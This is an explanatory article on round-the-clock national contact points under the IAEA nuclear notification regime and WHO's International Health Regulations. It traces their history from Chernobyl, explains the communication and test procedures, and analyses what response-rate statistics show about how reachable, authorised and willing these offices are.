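# Round-the-clock national contact points in international emergency regimes

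## What a national contact point does

A national contact point is an office that a government names to send and receive urgent official messages under an international agreement. It must be reachable at any hour. When a reactor leaks or an unfamiliar disease appears in one country, other governments need to hear about it quickly from someone who speaks for that country. The two largest networks of these offices deal with nuclear accidents and public health threats, and an international organisation coordinates each network.

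Under the emergency arrangements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state has a National Warning Point, which must be reachable 24 hours a day, and a Competent Authority, which may issue or answer emergency messages for the state. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre also works around the clock, receiving, checking and distributing reports of nuclear and radiological emergencies.

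The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, administers the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on reporting and responding to health risks that may cross borders. WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* puts the number of states that have agreed to follow them at 196. Each must keep a National IHR Focal Point, the health network's version of a national contact point.

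### One call at night

Suppose that at 2.40 on a Sunday morning, an officer at a WHO regional office reads local press reports that an unidentified fever has killed eleven dock workers in a port town in a week. The government has reported nothing, so the officer calls the country's focal point. For the call to be useful, someone has to answer, acknowledge the message, check that it is genuine, take it to the right officials, get a decision from them and send a reply.

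A focal point relies on a duty rota and a list of phone numbers to make sure someone answers. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, offers countries a template for running a focal point, the *Standard Operating Procedures* (2017). Under the template, WHO first calls the duty officer's official mobile phone, then a back-up such as the coordinator, then the senior official responsible for the focal point. Duty officers take turns, for example for two weeks at a time from eight o'clock on a Monday. In the invented country, the duty officer has left the phone on silent, so WHO calls the coordinator, who wakes up and answers.

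The duty officer confirms that she has the message and says that a short message from the office mailbox will follow. This takes little effort and commits her to nothing, but it shows that a person has received the message. For this reason, PAHO's email tests require the duty officer to answer within two hours and give the name of the person replying, which an automatic response could not supply.

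The coordinator does not recognize the caller, who could be a journalist or someone trying to start a panic. So she hangs up and calls the regional office on the number in her own directory. She has that number because states give WHO their focal points' details and WHO gives states the details of its own 24-hour units. For email, WHO's *National IHR Focal Point Guide* has a rule that focal points should write from an institutional address, never a private one. PAHO's template has no separate section on checking a caller's identity, so a country that adopts it has to work out this step for itself. The IAEA does not make its list of emergency contacts public. Its stated reason is to reserve the lines for emergencies, but restricting the list presumably also makes impersonation harder. Britain publishes its health focal point's number on a government website, which is less risky than it sounds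 if the officers on duty call back before they act.

Next, the coordinator has to pass the message on within the government, so she needs to know who has the relevant information. The surveillance unit would be an obvious start, then the port health service and the laboratory. If the "fever" turned out to be poisoning or radiation, she would need other people. PAHO's list of possible sources for such events includes civil defence, the armed forces, poison control and the country's liaison with the IAEA, so one event could involve both networks. On the nuclear side, this step can be a handover between two institutions, from the National Warning Point to the Competent Authority. In Austria, however, one body holds both roles, according to the *Emergency preparedness and response country fact sheet* (2024) from HERCA, an association of European radiation protection authorities.

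The officials then decide what is happening in the port town and what to tell WHO. Different people may make these two decisions. WHO's guide makes the focal point responsible for notifying but not necessarily for assessing the risk, so the office that sends the message may rely entirely on another office's judgement. In PAHO's template, a director or chief medical officer approves the text, a step called clearance, before the duty officer sends it. The template also allows for briefing the minister when the message is a formal notification, with a sample time limit of four hours. In the invented country, the laboratory has a provisional answer by mid-afternoon, and the director, reached at a family lunch, clears the reply by phone.

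The coordinator emails it to the regional office at 19.15, sixteen and a half hours after the phone rang, and copies WHO's office in the country.

Each link depends on the one before it, so a chain of moderately good links is rather unreliable. If each of the six links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). This figure is only an illustration, because real links are not independent. A short-staffed office, for example, probably fails at several of them on the same night. Still, it is a reason to be careful with tests that check only whether somebody answers.

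### What each message commits a state to

The WHO officer's call was a verification request, which asks a state about an event WHO has heard of from other sources. The coordinator's reply from the mailbox was an acknowledgement, which confirms that a message arrived and commits the state to nothing. If the government had found the outbreak first and reported it as the regulations require, that report would have been a notification. PAHO's (2023) slides for focal points show notifications going from the state to WHO and verification starting with WHO.

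WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines "verification" as a state providing WHO with information that confirms the status of an event on its territory. A WHO request for verification can also lead to a notification. Under the protocol *International Health Regulations 2005*, if British officials confirm an event that WHO has asked about and judge that it could become an international emergency, the focal point follows up with a formal written notification.

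The difference matters most when someone is counting replies. Within 24 hours of receiving a verification request, a state owes WHO both an initial reply or acknowledgement and whatever public health information is available. The coordinator's message from the mailbox would have met the first duty before three in the morning. If she had then gone back to bed and told nobody, the country would still have looked prompt and cooperative in a log of acknowledgements. The nuclear network has its own deadlines, set out in an IAEA operations manual, and counts of replies there call for the same caution.

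The regulations also let states consult WHO about events that fall short of the threshold for notification, and WHO encourages this. Even so, PAHO's template has a senior official approve a consultation before it starts.

### Why an office and not a person

Governments wrote offices into these agreements mainly because a focal point must be contactable at all times. WHO's guide treats it as obvious that no one person can manage that. WHO's *National Focal Points for the International Health Regulations* (2003), an early explanation for governments, described the focal point as a function that a national centre carries out. Named individuals in the centre keep the line open day and night, but they need not do the rest of the work themselves.

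WHO estimates that about 20% of the staff primarily responsible for focal points change each year, or roughly forty people across 196 countries. A directory that listed only personal names and mobile numbers would go out of date at the same rate. The letter that sets up a focal point, which the health ministry sends to WHO's Director-General in coordination with the foreign ministry, therefore gives the institution and office first. It then names the responsible individuals, and these names are to be updated whenever they change and confirmed once a year.

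A focal point writes to WHO on behalf of the state, no matter who is on duty. Having a single entry point lowers the risk that two ministries send different accounts of the same outbreak. In Britain, no other body is supposed to write to WHO directly on focal point business.

Choosing an office does not settle the rank of the person on duty, who may be quite junior on a Sunday night. The regulations leave the structure and placement of the office to each state. WHO advises governments to consider the legal and administrative powers their focal point will need, but this is only advice.

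### Why a secretariat sits in the middle

With WHO as the intermediary, a focal point needs one reliable line, to the contact unit in its regional office (there are six), and has to notify only one organisation when its number changes, instead of 195 governments. If the 196 states phoned one another directly, there would be 196 × 195 / 2 = 19,110 pairs, each needing working numbers at both ends.

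There is also a diplomatic reason. A question about cholera is more likely to seem like an accusation when it comes from a neighbour that might close the border than when it comes from WHO, whose staff put such questions to every country. The regulations explicitly allow WHO to ask on the basis of unofficial reports, so the officer who read about the dock workers was making a routine enquiry.

The centre can also make everyone use the same form. The IAEA's standard reporting forms cover the time, place and nature of an emergency, along with the data others need to judge a radioactive release. The forms are meant to prevent ambiguity, and this helps a great deal when tired officials who speak different languages are writing to each other. After receiving a report, the secretariat can send it to everyone at once. WHO does this through the Event Information Site, a password-protected website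 for focal points, and the IAEA uses its own secure site, USIE.

Sending a warning from one capital to another through Vienna or Geneva adds a step, because staff there have to receive, check and pass on the message before the receiving country can act. Neighbouring countries therefore keep direct lines too. Austria's fact sheet lists bilateral agreements with ten countries, among them Germany, Hungary and Ukraine. WHO's website for focal points lists contact details for all of them so that they can reach each other. The British guidance *International Health Regulations National Focal Point* covers communication between these national offices to trace the contacts of infected travellers.

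### Reachable, authorised, willing

Whether a chain like the one in the port town works depends largely on the reachability, authority and willingness of the country at the far end. Reachability is whether anyone answers. Authority is whether the people who answer may speak or act, or can quickly reach someone who may. Willingness is whether the government wants to share what it knows. A country can have one of these without the others more easily than one might expect.

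A national contact point can be easy to reach and still be slow to share information. For example, a focal point that shares a switchboard with the fire service may answer by the second ring at any hour, including holidays, and its country may come top in every communication test. But if its office needs a minister's signature to send anything beyond an acknowledgement, a minister who is reluctant to sign three weeks before the tourist season could delay the response.

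The neighbouring country is far ahead in legal terms, because a statute lets the head of its focal point notify WHO without anyone's approval. She does not use this authority. Her office closes at five, nobody has redirected the phone since the ministry moved buildings, and her government has made it known that it regards outbreak reports as an insult to the nation.

A government may want to report an emergency and still fail to do so because its contact arrangements are out of date or unclear. Suppose a fire breaks out at a plant that handles radioactive material, and the prime minister wants foreign help by morning. The IAEA's number for the country's warning point belongs to an official who has retired, and three agencies each believe that another is entitled to send the form, so neighbouring states learn of the fire from the prime minister's television address.

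These properties leave traces of very different quality. Anyone with a telephone can measure reachability, which makes it the natural thing to test. Authority shows up on paper, in the rules on who must clear what, and in practice as delay. In Britain, for example, even an informal word to WHO about an event that needs no notification waits for sign-off from the health ministry. Resolve to Save Lives (2025), a public health organisation, lists insufficient domestic authority to report among the difficulties of focal points, although nearly all states have designated one. (The amendments of 2024 to the health regulations add a "National IHR Authority", which sounds like a remedy. Its task under the amended text is to coordinate implementation, and it may be the same entity as the focal point or a different one.)

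Willingness is the hardest to observe, because a government that intends to keep quiet in a real event has no reason to do so in a drill. Even in a real event, it is difficult to tell unwillingness from a lack of authority. The regional office receives an acknowledgement and then nothing, whether the officer is not allowed to answer or the government refuses to. The best evidence would be a record of what the officials knew and why they held it back. PAHO's template recommends that focal points keep such a record, with the date of each assessment, the final decision about reporting to WHO and the justification for it, but this is an internal registry held by the country that has gone silent.

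## 1986 to 2004: Chernobyl and the first 24-hour warning points

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on the night of 25 to 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country for more than two days, and Sweden learned of the accident from its own instruments.

On the morning of Monday 28 April, radiation monitors at the exit of Forsmark, a nuclear power plant on the Swedish coast, sounded as employees walked out. Although the employees had only crossed open ground between the buildings and the gate, managers feared a leak at the plant and sent away about 800 people, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. A Forsmark radiology supervisor rang Studsvik, a research centre some 200 km down the coast, and heard that managers there also suspected a leak from one of their own laboratories, according to the supervisor's account in a log from the Dutch archive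 Laka.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives a timeline of Sweden's response. News from Forsmark reached the institute at about 10.00, and its emergency task force met at 10.30. At 12.15 the National Defence Research Institute, which ran sensitive air samplers to detect nuclear weapons tests, heard of the presumed leak. Its staff analysed a filter just taken from the Stockholm station, and the mix of radioactive elements on it pointed to a reactor accident. Wind tracks from the weather service showed that the air had come from the direction of Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 13.00 the Swedes had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

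The shortlist was ready three hours after the first report, which was fast. But some of the radiation protection institute's 25 permanent measuring stations had begun to register a rise in radiation on 27 April, and the institute didn't start collecting their data systematically until the 28th. Someone watching those stations around the clock might have raised the alarm a day earlier.

The Swedish embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe nuclear accident had probably happened in the south-west of the Soviet Union. According to the Kyiv Post, they denied it and still confirmed nothing when the embassy asked again that afternoon. Persson, the Swede who had traced the cloud, began to fear having caused a political crisis by mistake. RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark* reports that Soviet nuclear officials said they knew of no incident.

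That evening the Soviet news agency Tass acknowledged the accident in a statement that was 44 words long, according to a press report in Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the statement unprecedented.

### What Sweden had to do without

In 1986 Sweden had no focal point to call and no right to a reply within a day, unlike the WHO officer in the port town example. The IAEA had issued guidelines on exchanging information after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in the United States, but they were not binding. The Swedish embassy had to use ordinary diplomatic contacts, with no standard form for its question and no deadline for the answer. No one at the IAEA had the job of asking on behalf of every country under the radioactive cloud.

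Still, officials in Moscow did answer the same day, so a better phone list would have helped little. The problem was a lack of authority or willingness. It is hard to tell which, since the officials who said they knew nothing may have been telling the truth.

Sweden had more success with its neighbours. Its radiation protection institute contacted its Finnish counterpart and the Risø research centre in Denmark that day, and both confirmed raised readings. Specialists with no reason to withhold information could exchange it without a treaty.

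### The Early Notification Convention

The IAEA's General Conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It was to take effect thirty days after three states agreed to be bound. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, it entered into force on 27 October, so three states must have agreed almost at once. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations.

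The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires under article 2 that a state that has an accident "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. The state must give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. It must then promptly provide fuller information, including the assumed cause, the make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results and any protective measures. It has to provide only the data available to it at the time, so it can report before it understands what has happened, but a state that has taken few measurements can send little information.

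Article 7 created the contact points by requiring each state to make known which authorities and which point of contact will issue and receive these messages. The contact points, and one inside the IAEA, must be "available continuously". Martincic (2011) reads this as 24 hours a day, seven days a week, in a set of IAEA training slides titled *Emergency Preparedness and Response*. States must promptly report changes to their details, and the IAEA must keep the list current and circulate it.

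The duty to notify does not cover every nuclear accident. Under article 1 it applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The accident involves a facility or activity on the treaty's list, which runs from reactors and waste stores to medical radioisotopes and power sources in spacecraft.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The release has crossed an international border or may do so.
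- It could be significant for radiation safety in another state.

The list includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", so a military reactor counts, but it omits nuclear weapons. Weapons accidents fall under article 3, a voluntary clause under which states "may" report accidents outside article 1. Five states have voluntarily promised to report accidents with nuclear weapons or tests, according to the IAEA's *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities* (2001).

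The state where the accident happens decides whether the conditions hold. The officials at that 2001 meeting accepted this, noting that the state must use its "precautionary judgement" to determine what counts as an accident. The treaty sets no dose or quantity of radioactivity above which a release becomes significant for a neighbour. It also sets no number of hours for "forthwith", and does not specify whether the time starts when the accident happens, when the plant's operator notices, or when a ministry concludes that the cloud may cross the border. A government that wanted to delay could put off reaching that conclusion without admitting that it was late.

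The treaty also sets no penalty. Parties that disagree about it first consult each other. If they have not settled the dispute after a year, either may take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though states can opt out of this last step when they join. The procedure is far too slow to help in an emergency like Chernobyl, whose cloud reached Sweden within about two days.

The treaty also has a less obvious gap. Article 6 obliges a state to respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for more information, but only if it is already providing information under article 2. The treaty contains no counterpart to WHO's verification request. If Sweden had detected the cloud in 1987, it could have asked Moscow whether there had been an accident, but article 6 would not have obliged Moscow to reply.

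### Rumours and a real accident

In March 1987, instruments in five West European countries detected raised radioactivity. West Germany thought the probable cause was an accident at a nuclear power plant. The Soviet Union denied any recent reactor accident, and Tass called the allegations a "provocative fabrication", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tass Denounces Reports of Soviet Radiation Leak*.

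On 3 February 1988 a rumour of a second Chernobyl spread across Western Europe and briefly pushed up the dollar. This time a Soviet foreign ministry spokesman quickly denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Rumors Alarm West Europe*. The IAEA said the same day that it had received no report of an accident, a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Jittery at Rumors of Soviet Nuclear Accident*. In 1986 there had been no such place to check. But the statement was weak evidence that no accident had happened, because the IAEA would also have received no report if a government had judged that its accident would stay within its borders, or had kept quiet.

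The network operated during the accident at Tokaimura, Japan, although its treaty did not cover the event. At 10.35 on 30 September 1999, a uranium solution several times over the permitted mass set off a nuclear chain reaction in a tank at a fuel plant that continued on and off for some 17 hours. Three workers received very serious radiation doses. The authorities evacuated about 161 people and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors.

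The operator of the Tokaimura plant reported the accident to Japan's Science and Technology Agency at 11.15, according to a press chronology in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chronology and Press Reports of the Tokaimura Criticality* (1999). The IAEA learned of it at about 16.00 Japanese time (9.00 in Vienna), nearly five and a half hours after it began. Its staff then asked the Japanese authorities for more information. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Japan's national agencies did little until about 18.00, so part of the delay probably arose within Japan.

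The IAEA's *Accident at the Tokaimura Fuel Conversion Plant* (1999) noted that Japan supplied its information voluntarily and did not consider the Convention triggered. The IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999) took the same view because the accident had not caused a release across a border. Japan was probably right, but this argument relies on the outcome. Article 1 also covers a release that *may* cross a border, and officials had to judge whether that could happen while the chain reaction was still running.

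Other governments' contact points still sent the IAEA's emergency centre numerous requests for information, and the centre answered with six status reports that drew on what Japan had chosen to share. The 2000 edition of the IAEA's operations manual provides for a "warning message", also voluntary, that states can send to the centre for it to pass on.

### The manual, the centre and the website

Abel González of the IAEA recalled in the agency's *Report of the Second Meeting* (2003) that the Convention's drafters left the practical arrangements open and provided no formal way for the parties to meet and settle them. The job fell to the IAEA's staff, who told their governing board in September 1987 that they would write a manual. The first edition came out on 18 January 1989, according to its successor, the IAEA's *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* (2012). By then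 the treaty had been in force for more than two years.

The manual set out what the IAEA expected of states, but following it was voluntary. States therefore had a binding duty to be available continuously, but there was no binding test of whether they were meeting it.

The IAEA in Vienna also had to become reachable around the clock. In the early 1990s its emergency unit took reports during working hours. At other times, security staff checked incoming messages occasionally and phoned the experts if one reported an emergency. This was cheap, and presumably adequate for a handful of reports a year, but a message could sit unread between checks. According to the IAEA's timeline in *Prepared to Respond*, its Emergency Response Centre was established as a 24-hour warning point in 2000, although the agency already had a centre of that name during the Tokaimura accident.

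The 2000 edition of the manual also gave each state a single National Warning Point for both the Early Notification Convention and its companion treaty on emergency assistance. The IAEA let a few states keep existing national structures that did not fit this arrangement.

A password-protected website, ENAC, was in use by June 2001. At first, contact points could only read what the IAEA posted, and they had to remember to check it. Officials who had used the site in an exercise asked for alerts about new information and a way to upload their own. By June 2003, with American funding, states could submit their emergency forms over the internet, though fax was still the main channel. The IAEA replaced ENAC with USIE in 2011, during its response to the Fukushima accident, as World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications* reported.

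This work had a small budget, and officials at the 2001 meeting noted that the centre lacked the resources for its responsibilities. After the attacks of 11 September that year, other demands took up so much staff time that Norway convened a group of interested authorities in Oslo to keep the longer-term planning going.

### Early tests

By June 2001, nearly fifteen years after states adopted the Convention, the IAEA had tested communications with the contact points and presented the results at their first joint meeting. Officials from 66 states attended. They expressed concern about the results for some contact points, but their report contains no success rates. They also found several errors in the list of contact points and asked the IAEA to request updates at least twice a year.

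The same meeting discussed an international exercise based on a French drill at the Gravelines nuclear power plant. It involved 86 contact points in 55 states, and the IAEA sent about 20 messages, some of them late. States that join an exercise are likely to be better prepared, so the exercise is weak evidence of how prepared other states were.

At the second meeting, in June 2003, officials compared their national arrangements. Most said their Competent Authority would issue a notification without further government clearance. They also thought that news of an emergency at a nuclear installation would probably reach the authority within two hours. If they were right, the nuclear network had an advantage over a health focal point that waits for a director's signature. But the officials were describing their own systems, and nobody checked their accounts against a real emergency.

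The meeting also agreed on regular tests, starting in January 2004. Twice a year the IAEA would fax every National Warning Point without notice and expect an acknowledgement within 30 minutes. The Competent Authority for emergencies abroad would have until the next working day to confirm that it could open the website. A harder version, ConvEx-2a, would also run twice a year. The warning point would have to alert the Competent Authority, which would then open the website and confirm this to the IAEA, all within two hours of the IAEA's fax. Authorities would know the month of this test but not the day.

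In the port town example, ConvEx-2a covers the steps from answering the phone to finding the right officials. In a separate annual drill, authorities had an hour to fill in the emergency forms after receiving each part of an invented scenario, but they signed up for it in advance.

The meeting asked the IAEA to test contact points with low success rates more often and to share the results with all the authorities. It also wanted targets for how quickly, in a real accident, a state should notify the IAEA and the IAEA should tell everyone else. A group of national authorities drew up a proposal. When officials from 60 states considered it in July 2005, they agreed that the question needed more work but did not accept the approach, according to the IAEA's *Report of the Third Meeting* (2005). They asked the IAEA for "a more realistic proposal in line with actual capabilities".

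## 2005 to 2026: The nuclear network's deadlines and how many contact points meet them

Officials rejected the first proposal for time targets in 2005, but the IAEA's operations manual now contains suggested time limits. The current edition, dated 2019, took effect in February 2020. In July 2025 the Director General still cited the manual as the basis for emergency exercises (IAEA, *Nuclear and Radiation Safety*, 2025).

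The manual is still voluntary, and the Early Notification Convention requires only that states report "forthwith", so a state that takes five hours where the manual suggests two has not necessarily broken the treaty. The limits are still useful because they give the IAEA something to test against. In 2024, only 42% of contact points confirmed a test message.

### Who does what

The National Warning Point has the smallest job in the network, which is to acknowledge messages from the IAEA and pass them to the Competent Authority. A state can staff it around the clock or rely on an officer on call, as long as an incoming message will alert somebody at any time. The office needs a telephone, a fax machine and people who can handle a message in English. Its staff don't have to understand reactors, so a government can give the job to a police or civil defence control room that already operates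 all night. The drawback is that people in such a room mostly deal with events like burglaries and floods and rarely handle a nuclear message.

The manual gives the Competent Authority two roles. The authority for domestic emergencies, or CA(D), notifies the IAEA of an accident at home and answers questions about it. The authority for emergencies abroad, or CA(A), receives reports of accidents in other countries and assesses what they mean for its own population, including citizens who live near the foreign plant. The CA(D) needs quick access to the plant's operator and the right to speak for the state, while the CA(A) needs people who can interpret a radiation forecast. A small country may well give both roles to the same regulator. Countries without reactors also need a CA(D), since a stolen radiotherapy source can cause an emergency almost anywhere.

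A failure at the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna would affect every state, so the agency practises for one. The IAEA (2024) reported that the centre's response staff hold a full exercise every quarter, in which 35 to 40 people respond to a simulated emergency for eight hours. In May 2024 they held the exercise in a backup operations room at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, outside Vienna.

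Contact points need an account to use the USIE website. The IAEA and its member states run drills on a separate exercise version of the site, which they used for more than 50 exercises in the year to June 2024 and more than 28 in the following year.

Real accidents and incidents produce little traffic. Member states shared information on 17 events through USIE in the year to June 2024 and on 35 the following year. The war in Ukraine led to over 220 posts in the year to June 2025, or about four a week. Officers who log in every week to read these updates keep their passwords working, but frequent routine updates may make them slower to open new ones.

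The IAEA keeps fax as a backup to the USIE website mainly because the two fail for different reasons. To read a message on USIE, an officer needs an internet connection, a computer or phone, an account and a password. A fax prints in a known room, where whoever is on duty can read it. If a cyberattack or heavy traffic took USIE offline during an accident, the centre could still fax its message and receive completed forms. This advantage is shrinking because telephone companies are moving their lines onto internet technology and many offices now receive faxes as email attachments, so one network failure could cut off both channels. An office may also have got rid of its fax machine without telling the IAEA.

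### One message, six hours

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling one night and the plant declares a general emergency, the most serious class in the IAEA's safety standards, which means that people outside the plant's fence need protection. The CA(D) learns of it at 1.00. The table gives the time of each step in passing on the message if everyone uses all the time allowed by the manual's suggested limits.

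| Time | Who acts | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | CA(D) in the accident state | Learns of the general emergency | The clock starts |
| 3.00 | CA(D) in the accident state | Notifies the IAEA's centre | 2 hours |
| 3.15 | IAEA's centre | Acknowledges the notification | 15 minutes after the notification |
| 3.30 | IAEA's centre | Verifies the notification | 30 minutes after the notification |
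| 5.00 | IAEA's centre | Informs all states | 2 hours after the notification |
| 5.30 | Warning point in another state | Acknowledges the centre's message | 30 minutes (exercise target) |
| 7.00 | CA(A) in that state | Confirms that it has the message | 2 hours (exercise target) |

Before 3.00 the CA(D) has to fill in the standard form and get any clearance it needs. The form may contain little more than the name of the plant, the class of emergency and the time, which is acceptable because the treaty requires only the data available. Two hours is ample if the duty officer can send the form alone, but if a minister has to approve it, the officer could spend most of that time trying to reach the minister, who may be asleep.

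The centre's acknowledgement at 3.15 confirms to the CA(D) that the form arrived. Verification takes longer because staff in Vienna must be sure the message is genuine before they alert the world. The 1988 rumour of a second Chernobyl moved the dollar without any official message behind it, and a forged message could do more damage. Verification also depends on the contact list, because if staff call back to confirm the form, somebody in the accident state has to answer in the middle of the emergency.

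The centre then has up to 90 minutes to inform all states. The times for the foreign warning point and the CA(A) are targets from exercises.

On this schedule the accident state, the IAEA and the receiving state each get two hours, six in all. Six hours would have been a great improvement in 1986, when the cloud from Chernobyl took more than a day to reach Sweden, but it helps much less when a plant is near a border. In a wind of 5 metres per second, or 18 km an hour, a release that began at 1.00 would reach a town 40 km away in a little over two hours, while the centre was still checking the message. By 7.00 it would have travelled 108 km. A plant should declare a general emergency before radioactive material escapes if its operators can see the damage coming, which may give neighbouring states some extra hours. Those states still have good reason to keep direct lines to each other.

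The six hours also leave out the time before 1.00, when the plant's staff had to notice the fault, judge how serious it was and tell the authority. In the Tokaimura accident of 1999, the operator took 40 minutes to report to Japan's Science and Technology Agency, which it did at 11.15. If today's two-hour limit had applied from then, the IAEA would have known by 13.15 instead of about 16.00.

But a Japanese official could have replied that at 11.15 the agency had learned of an accident, but not yet of a general emergency. Officials in the accident state decide when an event becomes a general emergency, so if they decide late, they can be slow and still meet the two-hour limit. The Convention's conditions for notifying have the same weakness.

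People outside the CA(A) may know no more at 7.00 than they did at 1.00. Its officers have confirmed receiving the message, but they still have to assess it, brief ministers and decide whether to warn the public.

### How the IAEA tests the contact points

ConvEx-1, the IAEA's test of whether contact points can be reached and answer in time, covers the last two hours of the table. It runs as follows:

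1. The centre tells states in advance that a test will take place within a certain 14-day window, but does not disclose the hour.
2. At the chosen hour it sends a test message to the contact points.
3. Each National Warning Point has 30 minutes to acknowledge the message.
4. The CA(A) must also confirm. In the version called ConvEx-1a it has until the next working day, and in ConvEx-1b it has two hours.
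5. The centre compiles the statistics and shares them with the contact points on USIE.

The CA(A)'s deadline greatly affects what each exercise tests. If a ConvEx-1a message goes out at 20.00 on a Friday, the CA(A) can deal with it on Monday. A good ConvEx-1a result shows that somebody answers at the warning point and that the CA(A) can reply during office hours. In ConvEx-1b, the warning point has to reach the CA(A)'s duty officer that same evening, and the officer has to respond from wherever they are. Only ConvEx-1b tests the handover a state would rely on at 5.30 in the example.

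The warning point has the same 30 minutes as in the fax tests that officials agreed on in 2003. Technology is faster now, but the slow part is still waiting for a person to notice the message.

Announcing the window makes the test easier, because a state can tell its duty officers to expect something that fortnight. But a warning point that checks its phone numbers and passwords before a test will have working ones afterwards. The test remains somewhat difficult because states do not know the hour. An office open eight hours a day on weekdays is open for 80 of a fortnight's 336 hours, so if the centre picked the hour at random, about three tests in four would arrive when the office was closed.

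In any single test, however, the hour is easy for some countries and hard for others. A message sent from Vienna at 10.00 on a weekday reaches Paris in mid-morning and Wellington between 20.00 and 22.00, depending on the season. It would test whether people are at their desks in France and whether the night arrangements work in New Zealand. A message sent at 3.00 Vienna time would reverse this. The share of contact points that reply therefore depends partly on when the centre sends the message, even if the contact points themselves do not change.

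Individual duty officers also rarely face a test. The IAEA ran two ConvEx-1 tests in 2023. At that rate, and assuming the tests fell evenly, each officer at a warning point with ten on rotation would be on shift for a test about once in five years. A state that wants practised staff has to run its own drills.

The IAEA's other exercises go beyond reachability, but they involve fewer states. ConvEx-2 exercises practise particular tasks. In the year to June 2025, Chile hosted one that used the agency's tool for assessing nuclear security events, and South Korea, Malawi, the United States and Slovenia hosted exercises in assessing an emergency and predicting how it would develop. Another, in February 2025, tested how authorities inform the public, and organisations from 28 countries took part. The IAEA counted thirteen ConvEx exercises of all levels that year, including a full-scale ConvEx-3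 exercise that Romania hosted. At least eight of the thirteen were at level 2, so at most four were ConvEx-1 tests, and any annual figure for reachability comes from those few tests.

### What the 42% counts

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports that 51% of emergency contact points confirmed a test message in 2023 and 42% did in 2024. It also describes member states' participation as high in most ConvEx-1 and ConvEx-2 exercises.

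High participation and a 42% response rate can both be true, because participation is measured by state and the response rate by contact point, and a state can have several contact points. Over 124 member states, about 70% of the IAEA's 178 members at the time, took part in the ConvEx-1 and ConvEx-2 exercises of 2023. A state might count as a participant because one of its offices answered one message, even if its other offices did not answer.

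This makes it hard to translate 42% into a number of countries. If a state has three contact points, each with an independent 42% chance of replying, the chance that at least one replies is 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%. If the message has to pass through both the warning point and the CA(A), as in the example, the chance that both work is 0.42², or about 18%. The published figure is therefore consistent with the IAEA being able to reach somebody in four countries out of five, and also with the proper chain working in fewer than one in five. Offices in the same country are not independent, since a government that keeps one contact point in order probably keeps the others in order too. If replies were perfectly correlated, both chances would be 42%.

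The percentage also depends on which contact points the IAEA counts. They include those of international organisations as well as states, and an office that holds several roles might count once or several times. Dropping states that have never kept their details current would raise the percentage without making anyone easier to reach.

The IAEA counts contact points that confirmed a message through USIE "and through other communication channels such as email and fax". The most natural reading is that confirmation through any one channel counts, in which case 58% of contact points did not confirm through any of them. If the IAEA instead required confirmation through both USIE and another channel, the 58% would include contact points that replied through only one. For example, if 60 of 100 contact points returned the fax, 55 logged in to USIE and 42 did both, 73 would have replied in some way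 but only 42 would be counted. The published sentence also does not make clear whether a reply after the deadline counts.

The fall of nine percentage points is more worrying than the level, but it is weak evidence of a decline. If each year's figure is the average of two tests, one test at the previous year's 51% and another at 33% would give 42%. A holiday season, an awkward hour in the most populous time zones, or a change in the mix of ConvEx-1a and ConvEx-1b could produce such a result, as the CA(A) has far longer to reply in the easier version. Two annual figures are not enough to distinguish these causes from a real decline. They do show that, two decades after officials agreed on regular testing, many contact points still do not answer.

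The 42% reply rate also averages over countries that matter to the network in different ways. About thirty states operate nuclear power plants, and they are the most likely to have to send a warning that others urgently need. Because they make up less than a fifth of the IAEA's membership, the overall rate could be 42% whether all of them replied or several did not. Publishing separate rates for states with reactors and for their neighbours would make this clearer without naming any country.

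### Whether silent offices would answer in an accident

A contact point that ignores a test may still respond to a real emergency. The test is voluntary and labelled as a test, so a busy officer who sees that nobody is in danger can confirm it late or not at all. In an accident, the same officer would have every reason to act. The centre would presumably try other numbers if a state near the accident did not respond, and the news would soon be on television. A contact point can also receive a message, such as a fax, without confirming it.

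Some of the offices that did not respond, though, would fail just as badly on the night of an accident. Their number may belong to a closed office, or nobody may be at the night desk. An officer without a USIE account could not get one at 5.00 unless the centre's staff dropped other work to help.

The 58% of offices that did not respond therefore include some that could not and some that did not bother, and the network's reliability depends on the proportions. If most read the message and did not reply, the IAEA has a problem of motivation during drills. If most never saw it, more than a quarter of the network's listed contacts may be of little use in the first hours of an emergency. The IAEA could find out by telephoning a random sample of these offices after a test and asking whether the message had arrived. A hundred calls would be enough.

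The tests can also overstate a state's readiness. The states knew which fortnight the test would fall in, the message needed no judgement, and replying caused no embarrassment. An office that passes under those conditions could still fail when it has to wake a minister or when the power is out. Answering every test within ten minutes is good evidence that somebody is there, but it shows little about what would happen afterwards.

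ConvEx-1 also tests whether contact points receive messages, whereas the most damaging failure in 1986 was in sending them. A confirmed test message does not show that the CA(D) would recognise an emergency at home, or be allowed and willing to report it. However, a state whose contact details are wrong may have trouble with the centre's verification at 3.30, so poor reachability can also slow an honest report.

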